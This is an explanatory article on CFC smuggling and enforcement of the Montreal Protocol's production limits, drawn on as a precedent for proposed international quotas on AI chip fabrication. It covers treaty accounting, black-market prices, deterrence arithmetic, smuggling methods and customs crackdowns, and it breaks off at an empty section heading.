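# CFC smuggling and the Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure as a precedent for enforcing a quota on AI chip production

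## The CFC production limits and the idea of a quota on AI chip factories

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, signed on 16 September 1987, is the treaty through which governments first limited and later all but ended the manufacture of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of cheap and useful industrial chemicals. It capped how much each country could make, which few treaties about ordinary commercial goods have done. Holding countries and traders to the limits proved harder than agreeing on them. A black market grew in the 1990s, and in 1995 Russia and four other states gave notice that they might miss the phase-out deadline. Since 2025 a few researchers have proposed a similar cap on production of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, and the CFC record is some of the best evidence on how such a cap succeeds or fails.

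### What CFCs did, and the damage

CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and cost little to make. CFC-12 cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, CFC-11 formed the bubbles in insulating foam, and both propelled aerosol sprays. CFC-113 cleaned grease and solder residue off circuit boards.

CFCs were safe to use in a kitchen because they are so stable, but that stability also lets them reach the ozone layer. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over some years they drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. This is dangerous because stratospheric ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops. The chemists Mario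 Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974. In 1985 a team from the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared each spring, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

### The timetable

A state bound by the Protocol is called a party. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (a related group of fire-extinguishing chemicals) per person a year became Article 5 parties. They got later deadlines and access to a fund for the cost of switching to substitutes. Industrialised countries are usually called Article 2 parties.

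The first timetable was mild. Industrialised countries would freeze CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, then cut them to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to half from July 1998. The 80 per cent step still appears in the consolidated *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018). The parties soon tightened the timetable. Article 2 of the treaty lets a meeting of the parties adjust the limits on chemicals already listed, and an adjustment binds every party without new ratification. The *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* lists two sets of adjustments. The second yearly meeting, in 1990, set a complete phase-out for 2000, and the fourth, in 1992, brought it forward to 1 January 1996.

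The table lists the steps in their final form. Its third column covers the basic domestic needs allowance, the extra amount that industrialised countries could produce to supply Article 5 parties.

| From | Article 2 parties: limit, as a share of 1986 | Article 2 parties: extra production for Article 5 parties | Article 5 parties: limit, as a share of the 1995–97 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | 10% of 1986 production | no freeze yet |
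| January 1994 | 25% | 10% of 1986 production | no freeze yet |
| January 1996 | zero | 15% of 1986 production (rule rewritten in 1999) | no freeze yet |
| July 1999 | zero | as above | 100% |
| January 2003 | zero | 80% of the 1995–97 average of such production | 100% |
| January 2005 | zero | 50% of that average | 50% |
| January 2007 | zero | 15% of that average | 15% |
| January 2010 | zero | zero | zero |

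The parties kept the yearly limit on CFC production and consumption at 100 per cent of each party's 1986 level when they moved their accounts from a July start to the calendar year. The limit for the transition, from July 1991 to December 1992, was 150 per cent because that period lasted eighteen months.

The table's important feature for enforcement is the gap between 1996 and 2010. During those fourteen years, factories in industrialised countries could not legally make CFC-12 for sale at home but could make it for export to developing countries, while factories in China or India could make it under their own limits. Whether a shipment of the same chemical was legal therefore depended on where it was going.

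### How the treaty counts

The limits apply to two quantities, and neither word has its everyday meaning. The definitions stand in UNEP's *Article 1*, the current text as the United Nations Environment Programme publishes it:

production = output − amounts destroyed − feedstock

consumption = production + imports − exports

Destruction counts only if the plant uses a technology that the parties have approved. Feedstock is material that a factory uses up entirely in making other chemicals. "Consumption" therefore has little to do with use. A tonne of CFC-12 that sits in a warehouse for five years counts in the year of its manufacture or import, and the gas that leaks from an old refrigerator does not count. CFC inside a finished product does not count either, so a cylinder of CFC-12 is a controlled substance but the charge in an imported refrigerator is not.

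The chemicals also differ in how much ozone they destroy, so UNEP's *Article 3* requires each country to multiply its tonnage of each one by its ozone-depleting potential, which is 1.0 for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and 0.8 for CFC-113, and add up the results for the whole group. A country can make more of one CFC and less of another, provided the weighted total stays under the limit. Since January 1993, exporting countries have not been able to subtract shipments to countries outside the treaty, so any such sale leaves less for use at home.

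In a hypothetical industrialised country, production and consumption in 1986 were each 4,000 weighted tonnes. Its 1994 limit on each is a quarter of that, 1,000 tonnes. That year its plants make 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113. It destroys 50 tonnes of the CFC-12, and a plastics maker uses up 200 tonnes of the CFC-113 as feedstock. That leaves 950 tonnes of CFC-12, weighted at 1.0, and 300 tonnes of CFC-113, weighted at 0.8, so production is 950 + 240 = 1,190 weighted tonnes. The country imports 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports 300 tonnes of it to Article 5 parties, so consumption is 1,190 + 100 − 300 = 990 weighted tonnes.

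The country complies, because its consumption is just within the limit and its excess production is allowed. It produced 190 tonnes over the production limit, but it may produce up to 400 tonnes extra (10 per cent of its 1986 production) to meet the basic domestic needs of Article 5 parties, and 300 tonnes went to them.

If the 200 tonnes of "feedstock" actually went to a firm that cleans circuit boards, they would add 160 weighted tonnes to both totals. Consumption would rise to 1,150 tonnes, putting the country in breach even though its factories had produced the same amount. Under the original treaty, the totals would have been this high even if the 200 tonnes really had been used as feedstock, because the 1987 wording of UNEP's *Article 1* subtracted only what a country had destroyed. Much of the accounting depends on the declared use of each tonne.

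### The exceptions

The basic domestic needs allowance existed because Article 5 parties would still need CFCs for years, and might have built their own plants if their old suppliers had shut down. The allowance was 10 per cent of 1986 production until the ban took effect in January 1996, when it rose to 15 per cent. UNEP's *Article 2A* now sets the allowance from 1996 at each country's average production for this purpose in 1995 to 1997, but the parties added that baseline only in 1999. Under the allowance, an American or French producer could lawfully run a CFC plant after the ban, as long as the product went to a developing country.

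Countries nominated essential uses, and the parties decided on each nomination separately. They approved a quantity if the use was necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, and if neither a workable substitute nor enough existing stock was available. Most of the CFCs they approved this way were for asthma inhalers.

The Montreal Protocol did not limit the production of CFCs used as feedstock for other chemicals, because a CFC molecule that a factory has turned into something else cannot reach the stratosphere.

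Recycled CFC, recovered from old equipment, did not count as production either, and in 1992 the parties decided to leave used material out of the import and export figures too. The US federal regulation in CustomsMobile's *§ 82.1* likewise excludes used substances from consumption, along with goods only passing through the country. The exemption for used CFC was meant to keep existing refrigerators and car air conditioners running without new manufacture. But smugglers exploited the fact that recovered CFC-12, once cleaned, is chemically the same as new CFC-12.

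### What a fab quota would be

A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips, and an AI accelerator is a chip designed for training and running AI models. A fab quota would be an agreed limit on how many AI accelerators, or how much computing capacity, each fab or country may produce in a period. No such quota exists, and the limits that governments do impose are on trade. In March 2026, for example, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) described American plans to restrict how many accelerators any one Chinese company could buy. Such a rule would affect who gets the chips, but the manufacturer could still make as many as it can sell elsewhere.

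The case for going further starts from the fear that developers will build AI systems they cannot control. Software can be copied for free and is hard to police, whereas frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that come from very few plants. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines these chips require. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. Scher and colleagues add, however, that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

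*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest proposal for a quota. It aims to slow the growth of computing power so that safety testing and regulation can catch up. Governments would first agree on what counts as a high-performance chip, based on computing density, memory bandwidth or benchmark score. Chip-producing countries would then divide national quotas among their manufacturers, and a company would need a licence to produce above a set level. Inspectors would compare a tamper-proof log of every batch of wafers with factory output and shipping data. A firm that cheated could lose its licence or its access to lithography tools and design software. The proposal is modelled on the production quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets each year for controlled drugs, and on the output targets of the oil exporters'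 group OPEC. It does not give a figure for the quota.

By contrast, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, relies mainly on monitoring production. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre, and any plant where they could not do this would have to stop production. The only cap is optional and appears in the seventh paragraph of the article on chip production, under which an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production". The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, while preventing a country from stockpiling chips it could use to develop superintelligence soon after quitting the treaty. The group considered an outright ban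 on new chips as a fallback if monitoring proved infeasible, but preferred to keep the benefits of using AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes plants that must accept monitoring or shut down, but omits the annual limit.

The fab quota is a minority idea even among people who want strict control of AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps only in the two just described, one of which Koopmanschap co-wrote. Six of the eight would track chip production, and seven would keep a register of where chips are. Elsewhere, a cap tends to appear as an example. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists "a maximum number of chips" among the things fab inspectors might check.

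Part of the reason is technical. A quota limits only new chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist. Better algorithms also let each chip do more. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continues, a fixed yearly output of chips would support increasingly capable systems, and a quota would have to shrink, or come with limits on training and research, just to keep capabilities from rising. CFCs didn't pose this problem, because a tonne of CFC-12 did the same damage in 1996 as in 1986.

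The political opposition is broader, and most of it concerns measures much milder than a fab quota. In 2025 the US Senate passed a provision giving American customers first refusal on AI chips before export. The Washington think tank CSIS opposed even that in *GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. President Trump rejected a slowdown that month, arguing that America must stay ahead of China, as Hsiao reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026). There is some pressure the other way. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, which Barrett described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), would ban superintelligence permanently and create a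 federal department to police the industry. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and that the treaty would give up America's lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

The Montreal Protocol began by freezing each industrialised country's CFC production at its own output in a base year. A chip quota set the same way would lock in the lead of whichever country was ahead in that year. China would likely object to such a quota. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will refuse any deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

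## Why smuggling CFCs paid

A limit on a useful product raises its price in the countries that apply the limit, and anyone who can bring it in from elsewhere can profit from the difference. The American market for CFC-12 is the best-documented case. The United States taxed the chemical while phasing it out, so smugglers could sell at a price raised by both the scarcity and the tax, without paying the tax.

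### How the price rose

In the 1980s DuPont's Freon, the best-known brand of CFC-12, sold for $1 a pound wholesale. By the summer of 1995 it cost $8 to $10, of which $5.35 was federal excise tax, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cost of Coolness Makes Hot Topic*. American plants stopped making CFCs for the home market at the end of that year. In January 1997 experts on the trade told the Associated Press that CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and would sell for $13 to $20 on the American black market.

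US production of CFCs fell from 311,021 weighted tonnes in 1986 to 78,208 in 1994, 34,728 in 1995 and 676 in 1996, according to UN data in Seattle Central College's *US Production of Group I CFCs*. Demand fell much less, because the air conditioners in about 80 million cars built before 1994 still ran on CFC-12 and could not use anything else without conversion. Conversion cost up to $300 according to the Justice Department, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*, or up to $1,000 according to Sheff's *The Chilling Effect*. A recharge that had cost about $20 a few years earlier could now cost $200, but for the owner of an ageing car that was still cheaper than conversion. By the end of 1995, owners had replaced the CFC-12 system in only about 5,000 of some 90 million cars, according to Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, an analysis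 for the US tax agency.

The country had plenty of CFC in stock, 90 to 150 million pounds by an estimate Boroshok cites, but large companies had tied up about nine-tenths of it under long-term contracts. Small firms competed for the rest at $28 to $40 a pound. *Customs Agents Crack Down On Freon Vendors* (Chatterjee, 1997) quotes a Miami appliance dealer who had paid $125 for a cylinder in 1992 and $210 in 1993. By 1997, a cylinder cost as much as $900 for a buyer who wanted only one or two. Small repair shops were therefore the smugglers' natural customers, and those that bought legally lost business. A Manhattan garage owner told The Christian Science Monitor that customers who heard the new price often went to competitors supplied by the black market.

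### Tax and quota rent

The statute, printed in OpenJurist's *Subchapter D*, taxed each pound at a base amount multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential. That potential is 1 for CFC-12, so it was taxed at the full base amount. This was $5.35 in 1995 and rose by 45 cents a year, to $5.80 in 1996 and $6.25 in 1997. Dealers could not avoid the increases by stockpiling, because each January they owed the difference between the old and new rates on whatever they had in stock. Smuggling a pound of CFC-12 for sale in 1997 therefore avoided the $6.25 in tax paid on a new legal pound.

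Scarcity alone would also have raised the price. Suppose that a pound costs $1 to make and that a limit holds sales to a quantity for which buyers will pay $7 a pound. The manufacturer earns an extra $6 on each pound because the limit lifts the price above cost. Economists call this extra profit quota rent. If the government then adds a tax of $5 a pound, the price stays at $7, because buyers will not pay more for that quantity. The manufacturer keeps $1 of the rent and the treasury takes $5. Boroshok likewise argues that limits on CFC production push up the price "regardless of the imposition of tax", and that the tax captures money that would otherwise have gone to producers.

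A smuggler who can also get the chemical for $1 makes $6 a pound with or without the tax. Abolishing the tax would have returned money to the manufacturers without making smuggling any less attractive. A cap on AI chips would create the same kind of margin without a tax. In the European Union, where the American tax did not apply, a smuggler could still buy CFC-12 in China for $2 a kilogram and sell it for $35, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023). The agency, a London campaign group, has tracked the trade since the mid-1990s.

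All of this assumes that the limit holds sales down, and in 1995 it barely did. The treaty allowed the United States a quarter of its 1986 production that year, about 77,800 weighted tonnes, and American plants made less than half of that. When factories have quota to spare, a tax does raise the price, since they could make more if buyers would pay for it. Cylinder prices fit this reading. The table compares figures from the Roanoke Times' *CFCs Exported Legally, but Smuggled In* (1995), which reprinted a New York Times story, with Chatterjee's from early 1997.

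| 30-pound cylinder of CFC | September 1995 | February 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the United States | $242 | $500 |
| Price abroad | $70 (Europe) | $35 |
| Gap | $172 | $465 |
| Excise tax a smuggler avoided | $160.50 | $187.50 |
| Remainder | $11.50 | $277.50 |

In 1995 the tax accounted for almost the entire price gap. The European price may already have included some quota rent, since EU production had ended that January, but even if the smuggler had paid only $35, the tax would have been more than three-quarters of the gap. By 1997 the tax's share had fallen to about 40 per cent. The rest also covered import duty, freight and dealers' margins, so not all of it was quota rent, but those costs are very unlikely to have risen by more than $250 a cylinder in eighteen months. The tax made smuggling profitable before the ban, but scarcity alone would have made it profitable afterwards.

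### What it would have taken to deter a smuggler

A smuggler pays for the goods whatever happens, sells them only if they get through, and pays a penalty only if caught. For a single shipment:

expected profit = (1 − p)·s·Q − c·Q − p·F

Here p is the chance of seizure, s the sale price per pound, c the cost per pound, Q the number of pounds and F the penalty. Smuggling stops paying when the result falls below zero.

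*Holes in the Ozone Treaty*, a 1995 news report, describes a Florida case in which each container held roughly 18 tonnes, or about 39,700 pounds. At early 1997 prices, with c at $2 a pound and s at $13, the bottom of the range, a load of that size costs $79,400 and sells for $516,100. If customs takes the goods and imposes no other penalty, the smuggler breaks even when (1 − p) × 13 = 2, or when p is about 85 per cent. A smuggler who lost five containers out of six would still make a profit of $39,700. At a sale price of $20 a pound, the break-even point is 90 per cent.

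No customs service catches anything close to that share, so the penalty has to make smuggling unprofitable. Expected profit falls to zero when the penalty is F = Q × [(1 − p)·s − c] ÷ p.

| Chance of seizure | Penalty needed per container |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $17 million |
| 5% | $8.2 million |
| 10% | $3.9 million |
| 25% | $1.2 million |
| 50% | $0.36 million |
| 85% | none |

The penalty needed to make smuggling unprofitable falls steeply as the chance of seizure rises. Raising that chance from 5 to 10 per cent cuts the penalty by more than half, because customs takes the cargo more often and can impose the fine twice as often.

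The real chance of seizure was probably near the top of the table. By January 1997 American agencies had seized 1.5 million pounds since 1994, while officials put the illegal trade at 20 million pounds in 1996 alone. If the trade was that large in each of the three years, the agencies caught 2.5 per cent. Actual fines were far below $17 million. One Miami dealer in Chatterjee's report got a year in prison and a $100,000 fine. At a 5 per cent chance of seizure, that fine takes only $5,000 off an expected profit of about $411,000. The law allowed much larger fines, and two other dealers who pleaded guilty in 1995 faced up to ten years in prison and $8.8 million in fines. At the same chance of seizure, a fine of $8.8 million would have been about enough to offset the expected profit on one container, if courts had imposed it every time.

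The formula leaves out prison, which for many people would matter more than the money. Sheff describes a father and son caught by border police as they waded across the Rio Grande with two cases of refrigerant each. A customs agent told Sheff that many smugglers would never otherwise have considered breaking the law. A few months in jail might deter such people when a fine would not. But avoiding prison would have to be worth millions of dollars to a smuggler to close the gap in the table.

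It also leaves out the cost of moving the goods. Two smugglers in the Christian Science Monitor's report paid a customs broker $24,750 for false papers and were to pay $33,000 for each later container. Sheff mentions a Georgia man who paid border officials $50,000 a load. A $50,000 payment spread over 39,700 pounds adds about $1.26 to the cost of a pound and lowers the break-even chance of seizure from 85 to 75 per cent. Freight and storage would lower it further, though probably not to a seizure rate that customs could achieve.

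Treating seizure and punishment as one event is another simplification. Customs can seize a cargo without finding its owner, and prosecutors can use shipping records to convict someone whose goods all got through. A conviction may also end a smuggler's whole business. A smuggler who sends twenty containers, each with a 5 per cent risk of seizure, has a 64 per cent chance of losing at least one, and the investigation that follows may uncover the others.

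The sale price also depends on enforcement, although the formula holds it fixed. Smuggled goods push the price down when they get in easily. British dealers had expected CFC prices to jump after the EU's production ban of January 1995, but The Independent reported that they stayed flat or rose only slowly, a sign of ample supply. Duncan Brack of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, quoted in Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes*, said in 1996 that the price of CFC-12 had risen twelvefold in the United States since the phase-out but only three- or fourfold in Europe, where the ban came a year earlier. The American excise tax explains part of that difference. A crackdown raises the price by making contraband scarcer, so the remaining smugglers earn more. An earlier Down To Earth report links a tenfold rise in American prices, to about $600 a cylinder, to the customs campaign that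 began in early 1995. The production ban took effect during the same period, so the campaign cannot account for the whole increase. But higher prices also lead car owners to convert sooner, which was the purpose of the phase-out.

According to Sheff, a garage could buy a smuggled 30-pound canister for $400 and charge customers as much as $80 a pound, a gain of up to $2,000. If the smuggler had bought the CFCs for $2 a pound, the smuggler and any middlemen shared $340 of the garage's $400.

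### How large the trade was

The estimates vary by a factor of two or more, and several of them are probably the same guess in different units.

The European estimate has the clearest method. Analysts started from the sales of the Dehon Group, which had about a third of Europe's CFC business, and scaled them up to the whole market. They then subtracted every legal source of supply. *It comes and it goes* puts 1995 sales at 14,000 tonnes, of which 5,000 came from stock and 1,000 from recycling, so the other 8,000 must have been smuggled. For 1996 the same calculation gave 9,500 − 2,000 − 1,000 = 6,500 tonnes. The figure for st

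ocks is the least certain, because companies had good reason to keep it private. If dealers sold 2,000 tonnes more from stock than the analysts assumed, the smuggling estimate would be 2,000 tonnes too high. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that other industry analysts of the time put the European black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year.

The highest estimate of CFC smuggling into the United States came from Ozone Action, an environmental group in Washington. In September 1995 it announced that smugglers were bringing in up to 22,000 tons a year, a third of the amount sold in the country. Its researcher, Jim Vallette, had talked to distributors and gone through shipping records from around the world. The group wanted all CFC production to stop, including legal American production for export, so a large black market helped its case. Thomas Watts-FitzGerald, a federal prosecutor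 in Miami who had handled several smuggling cases, told the New York Times that officials had reached an informal consensus in 1994 of about 10,000 tons a year, and that recent prosecutions had probably reduced the amount.

In January 1997 officials told reporters that 20 million pounds of CFCs had entered illegally in 1996. That is 10,000 short tons, the same as the 1994 consensus. Boroshok also gives 20 million pounds but cites a trade journal from July 1995, so the figure is older than the year officials applied it to. Sheff's total of 60 million pounds over three years is the same figure multiplied by three. Officials seem to have kept repeating an old guess while legal production ended and prices rose sharply. The $100 million a year in lost tax that Boroshok quotes is not separate evidence either, because 20 million pounds taxed at $5.35 a pound comes to $107 million.

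The Environmental Investigation Agency gives a range of 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 for 1994–95, taken from a 2021 US regulation. The agency does not explain how officials arrived at the range or make clear whether it covers one year or both.

A single prosecution gives firmer evidence that the trade was large. *Holes in the Ozone Treaty* reports that a Florida woman was guilty of smuggling 209 containers of 18 tons each, or about 3,760 tons in total. Sheff dates her company's shipments from December 1993 to March 1995, so one firm was bringing in around 3,000 tons a year. That makes 10,000 tons from all firms easy to believe, but it is much harder to say whether the true figure was closer to 10,000 or 22,000.

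The lowest estimate of worldwide smuggling in the mid-1990s is 20,000 tonnes a year, from *Unfinished Business*, the Environmental Investigation Agency's 2001 report. Down To Earth gives 30,000 tonnes, mostly from Russian factories. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs* gives the highest estimate, up to 38,000 tons or a fifth of the legal trade, but says the scale "can only ever be estimated" from market intelligence and seizures. The regional figures add up to a similar range. The American consensus and the Dehon-based estimate for 1995 total about 17,000 tonnes, while Ozone Action's figure and the top of the other European range total about 40,000. Some of the gas passed through Europe on its way to America, so the higher total may count part of it twice.

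### The comparison with cocaine

Accounts of the black market often say that CFCs ranked second only to cocaine among the goods smuggled through Miami. The claim goes back at least to 1995, when The Christian Science Monitor, citing the US Customs Service, reported that refrigerant was the second-largest illegal import by dollar value at the port of Miami, after cocaine. Watts-FitzGerald later told Sheff, more precisely, that the value of "intercepted CFCs" was second to that of intercepted drugs.

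Retellings often omit the word "intercepted", which changes the claim. The Environmental Investigation Agency credits the saying to a "Florida State Attorney", perhaps a garbled reference to Watts-FitzGerald, and applies it to everything smuggled through the port. *It comes and it goes* calls CFCs the most valuable commodity in Miami after cocaine. Customs officers can count only the goods they catch, which depend on what they look for, and a federal task force had been looking for CFCs since October 1994. The value of the seizures was also modest. According to the Los Angeles Times, all the CFCs seized nationwide between 1994 and January 1997 were worth at most $18 million.

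Another version compares profit instead of volume. Welch (2017), in *HFC Smuggling*, quotes an assistant US attorney saying that importers of illegal CFCs got "a better return on their investment than cocaine". That could be true even if the CFC trade was far smaller than the cocaine trade.

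## How illegal CFCs reached buyers, and what customs and licensing did about it

Most of the CFCs on the black market came from factories that operated openly. In January 1997 American officials told the Associated Press that the main sources appeared to be Russia, India and China. Russian plants were still running after the 1996 deadline, and Indian and Chinese plants had until 2010 to close. China raised its output from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, and by the late 1990s it had replaced Russia as the main supplier of smuggled CFCs.

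Official accounts may still have left out some of the output of these known factories. *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006), a study for the treaty's parties by the London institute Chatham House and the Environmental Investigation Agency, points out that in 1995 countries reported consuming 27,000 weighted tonnes more CFC than they reported producing. The gap was about a tenth of world consumption, yet nobody noticed a shortage. The treaty's technical advisers could not tell whether governments had overstated consumption or understated production.

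Because CFCs were so easy to obtain, a smuggler's main task was to get them into a country that no longer accepted them. The larger operators often did this openly, by declaring a shipment as something the rules allowed.

### Goods in transit

A cylinder of CFC-12 shipped through Miami to Jamaica counts towards Jamaica's consumption, not America's. The parties confirmed in 1992 that when goods only change ships in a third country, the country of origin reports an export, the country of destination reports an import, and the transit country reports nothing. This rule prevents double counting, but it leaves no record in the transit country, where the goods are easiest to divert from the legal trade.

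Diversion means moving legally made goods to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. In the early American cases, it usually happened in Miami. Brokers in Europe bought Russian CFCs and shipped them to Florida, declared as bound for legal markets in Latin America or the Caribbean, but the goods went to American buyers. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, one Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes and filed manifests stating that the material had been re-exported. Its manager got five years in prison. This was probably the firm behind the 209 containers described earlier.

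In July 1998, Ernesto and Antonio Medina, who ran a freight-forwarding company in Brownsville, Texas, on the Mexican border, admitted helping to bring in 1,200 thirty-pound cylinders of CFC-12 from Russia three years earlier. The gas came in on the understanding that it would go on to Mexico, but it went by truck to Long Island, where it was worth about $720,000, or $20 a pound. *Two Texas Men Admit to CFC Smuggling* (1998), a US Environmental Protection Agency press release, gives the maximum sentence for each man as five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Their company faced a fine of up to $500,000.

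### Repackaging in Europe

European law let companies import goods with tax advantages, do some work on them and export them again, under a procedure called inward processing relief. With CFCs, the work was usually just repackaging. Brack and colleagues report that officials rarely checked whether the chemicals left, and the EU later ended the procedure for CFCs.

Smugglers combined this exception with others. Brokers, some working from Tallinn in Estonia, bought new CFCs in Russia and declared them as recycled. The gas went to Britain for inward processing, where it was given an official destination in Latin America or the Caribbean, but it ended up on the American market. At each border the consignment fell under a rule that allowed it through, so an official who checked only the papers would have found nothing wrong.

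### New CFCs sold as recycled

Industrialised countries continued to admit recovered CFCs under the exemption for them. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British subsidiary of an American company to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia. The Environmental Investigation Agency calls that amount unfeasible, because Russia was still making new CFCs and gave nobody a reason to collect old ones. If a household refrigerator holds a quarter of a kilogram, 2,000 tonnes would be enough for eight million refrigerators.

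*Customs inquiry into secret trade in CFCs* (Schoon, 1995) gives a lower figure for the legal trade. It reports that by September of that year the Commission had allowed 500 tonnes of Russian CFCs into Britain for recycling or destruction. The two figures may refer to different licences or different dates. Whichever is right, trade statistics showed that 3,800 tonnes had arrived from Russia in the first six months alone. Manufacturers of CFC substitutes noticed the discrepancy in this public data and alerted the government.

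Some traders disguised new CFCs as recycled ones. In 1997 the Environmental Investigation Agency set up a front company and asked Chinese exporters for CFCs to sell in Europe. One supplier offered false recycling certificates. Another said that some clients asked the firm to "reduce purity and make R12 like recycled" (R12 is the refrigerant name for CFC-12). Adding a little oil or water contaminated the gas enough that a laboratory test would support the false declaration.

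In a South African scheme exposed in 2003, smugglers brought in new CFCs through neighbouring countries, filled the cooling equipment of gold mines with them, and drained them soon afterwards. They then exported the gas to the United States as recycled, and it had in fact been inside a refrigeration system. American officials responded by refusing all further licences for "recycled" CFCs from South Africa, presumably because they could not tell honest shipments from dishonest ones.

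### False labels

Most refrigerants are colourless, odourless gases, so customs officers cannot identify them without testing. A smuggler could label CFC-12 as HCFC-22, a less damaging refrigerant that was still legal, or as HFC-134a, its ozone-safe replacement. This required no exemption for CFCs, as long as a similar-looking gas could be traded legally.

In the late 1990s, false labelling replaced false claims of recycling as the main way to smuggle CFCs into Europe. In 1998 a trader in the Chinese port of Ningbo offered undercover investigators a container of CFC-12 marked as HCFC-22, and claimed to have supplied an Italian buyer with about six containers a year since 1995. Customs data from the period show rising HCFC imports from China into Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands, even though European factories could still make HCFCs. The rise fits what the traders were saying, but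 the imports may have been real HCFCs that were simply cheaper than European ones.

Smugglers also disguised CFCs to get them past inspections. In July 2003 Philippine officials opened two containers from Shanghai and found two layers of genuine HCFC-22 cylinders by the doors, with 2,076 cylinders of CFC-12 behind them. Other smugglers added nitrogen to a cylinder so that its pressure matched that of the gas on the label. The most elaborate device Brack and colleagues describe, found in Taiwan, was a cylinder with a small compartment of legal gas directly under the valve, so that a sample taken there would contain only legal gas.

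### Small loads over the Mexican border

Mexico was an Article 5 party, so shops there could sell CFC-12 legally for years after the American ban. Marc Gwaltney, a US customs official, described a taco stand in Tijuana where a customer could buy a one-pound can of Freon and walk back over the border with it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market*, which quotes Gwaltney, also mentions loads that crossed in boxes marked "tomatoes".

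Smugglers carried CFCs from Mexico into California without claiming a false exemption. Mexico's phase-out deadline was later than that of the United States, so CFCs were still sold openly within walking distance of the border. A 30-pound cylinder held far less than an 18-tonne container, but far more people could carry one.

### The American crackdown

In January 1995, a Miami grand jury charged two people under the Clean Air Act with smuggling 100 tons of CFC-12, the first known criminal case. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* (1994), gives the wrong year. It is dated Wednesday 18 January 1994, but 18 January fell on a Wednesday in 1995.

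Customs, the EPA, the Justice Department and other agencies worked together on Operation Cool Breeze, the main federal effort in Miami. By January 1999 they had seized more than 1 million pounds of CFCs, won 17 convictions and recovered $5.4 million from overseas accounts, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Customs officers alone would have struggled to do this, because a diverted shipment often had valid papers when it arrived. Investigators could detect the offence only by checking whether the goods had left the country again or by following the money.

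Nationwide, the agencies caught only a small part of the trade. From 1994 to January 1997 they seized 1.5 million pounds of CFCs, equal to 7.5 per cent of the estimated trade in 1996 alone.

In January 1997 the Justice Department announced indictments in Los Angeles, San Diego, Houston, Miami, Philadelphia and Savannah, a list that reflects how the trade had moved. George Weise, the head of the customs service, told the Los Angeles Times of a "dramatic shift" from Miami to the Mexican border, much like the one customs had seen with drugs. Keith Prager, a customs agent in Miami, later said that the operation had taught smugglers to "try it someplace else", so successful enforcement in one port was a poor measure of success overall.

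One of the January 1997 cases shows how hard the recycling exemption was to police, even with the goods in hand. Prosecutors charged the head of a California recycling company with illegally importing 28 one-ton containers of used refrigerant. The defendant said the gas came from Britain and Australia, that the company had followed both countries' rules, and that the EPA had failed to answer its import petitions within the required 15 days. The dispute was about whether the importer had permission, and didn't depend on whether the refrigerant was really used.

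Between 1998 and mid-2003, 119 defendants pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Courts imposed a total of 76 years in prison, $40 million in fines and $30 million in restitution, and the agencies seized another 900 tonnes of CFCs. Penalties varied widely, but the average per defendant was about eight months in prison and a fine of $336,000. That fine is far below the millions of dollars per container that deterrence would have required at early 1997 prices. The group nonetheless says the prosecutions created an effective deterrent. Prison and the loss of a business probably deterred some people, but demand was also falling as old cars were scrapped, and it is impossible to separate the two effects using these figures.

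### Europe's slower start

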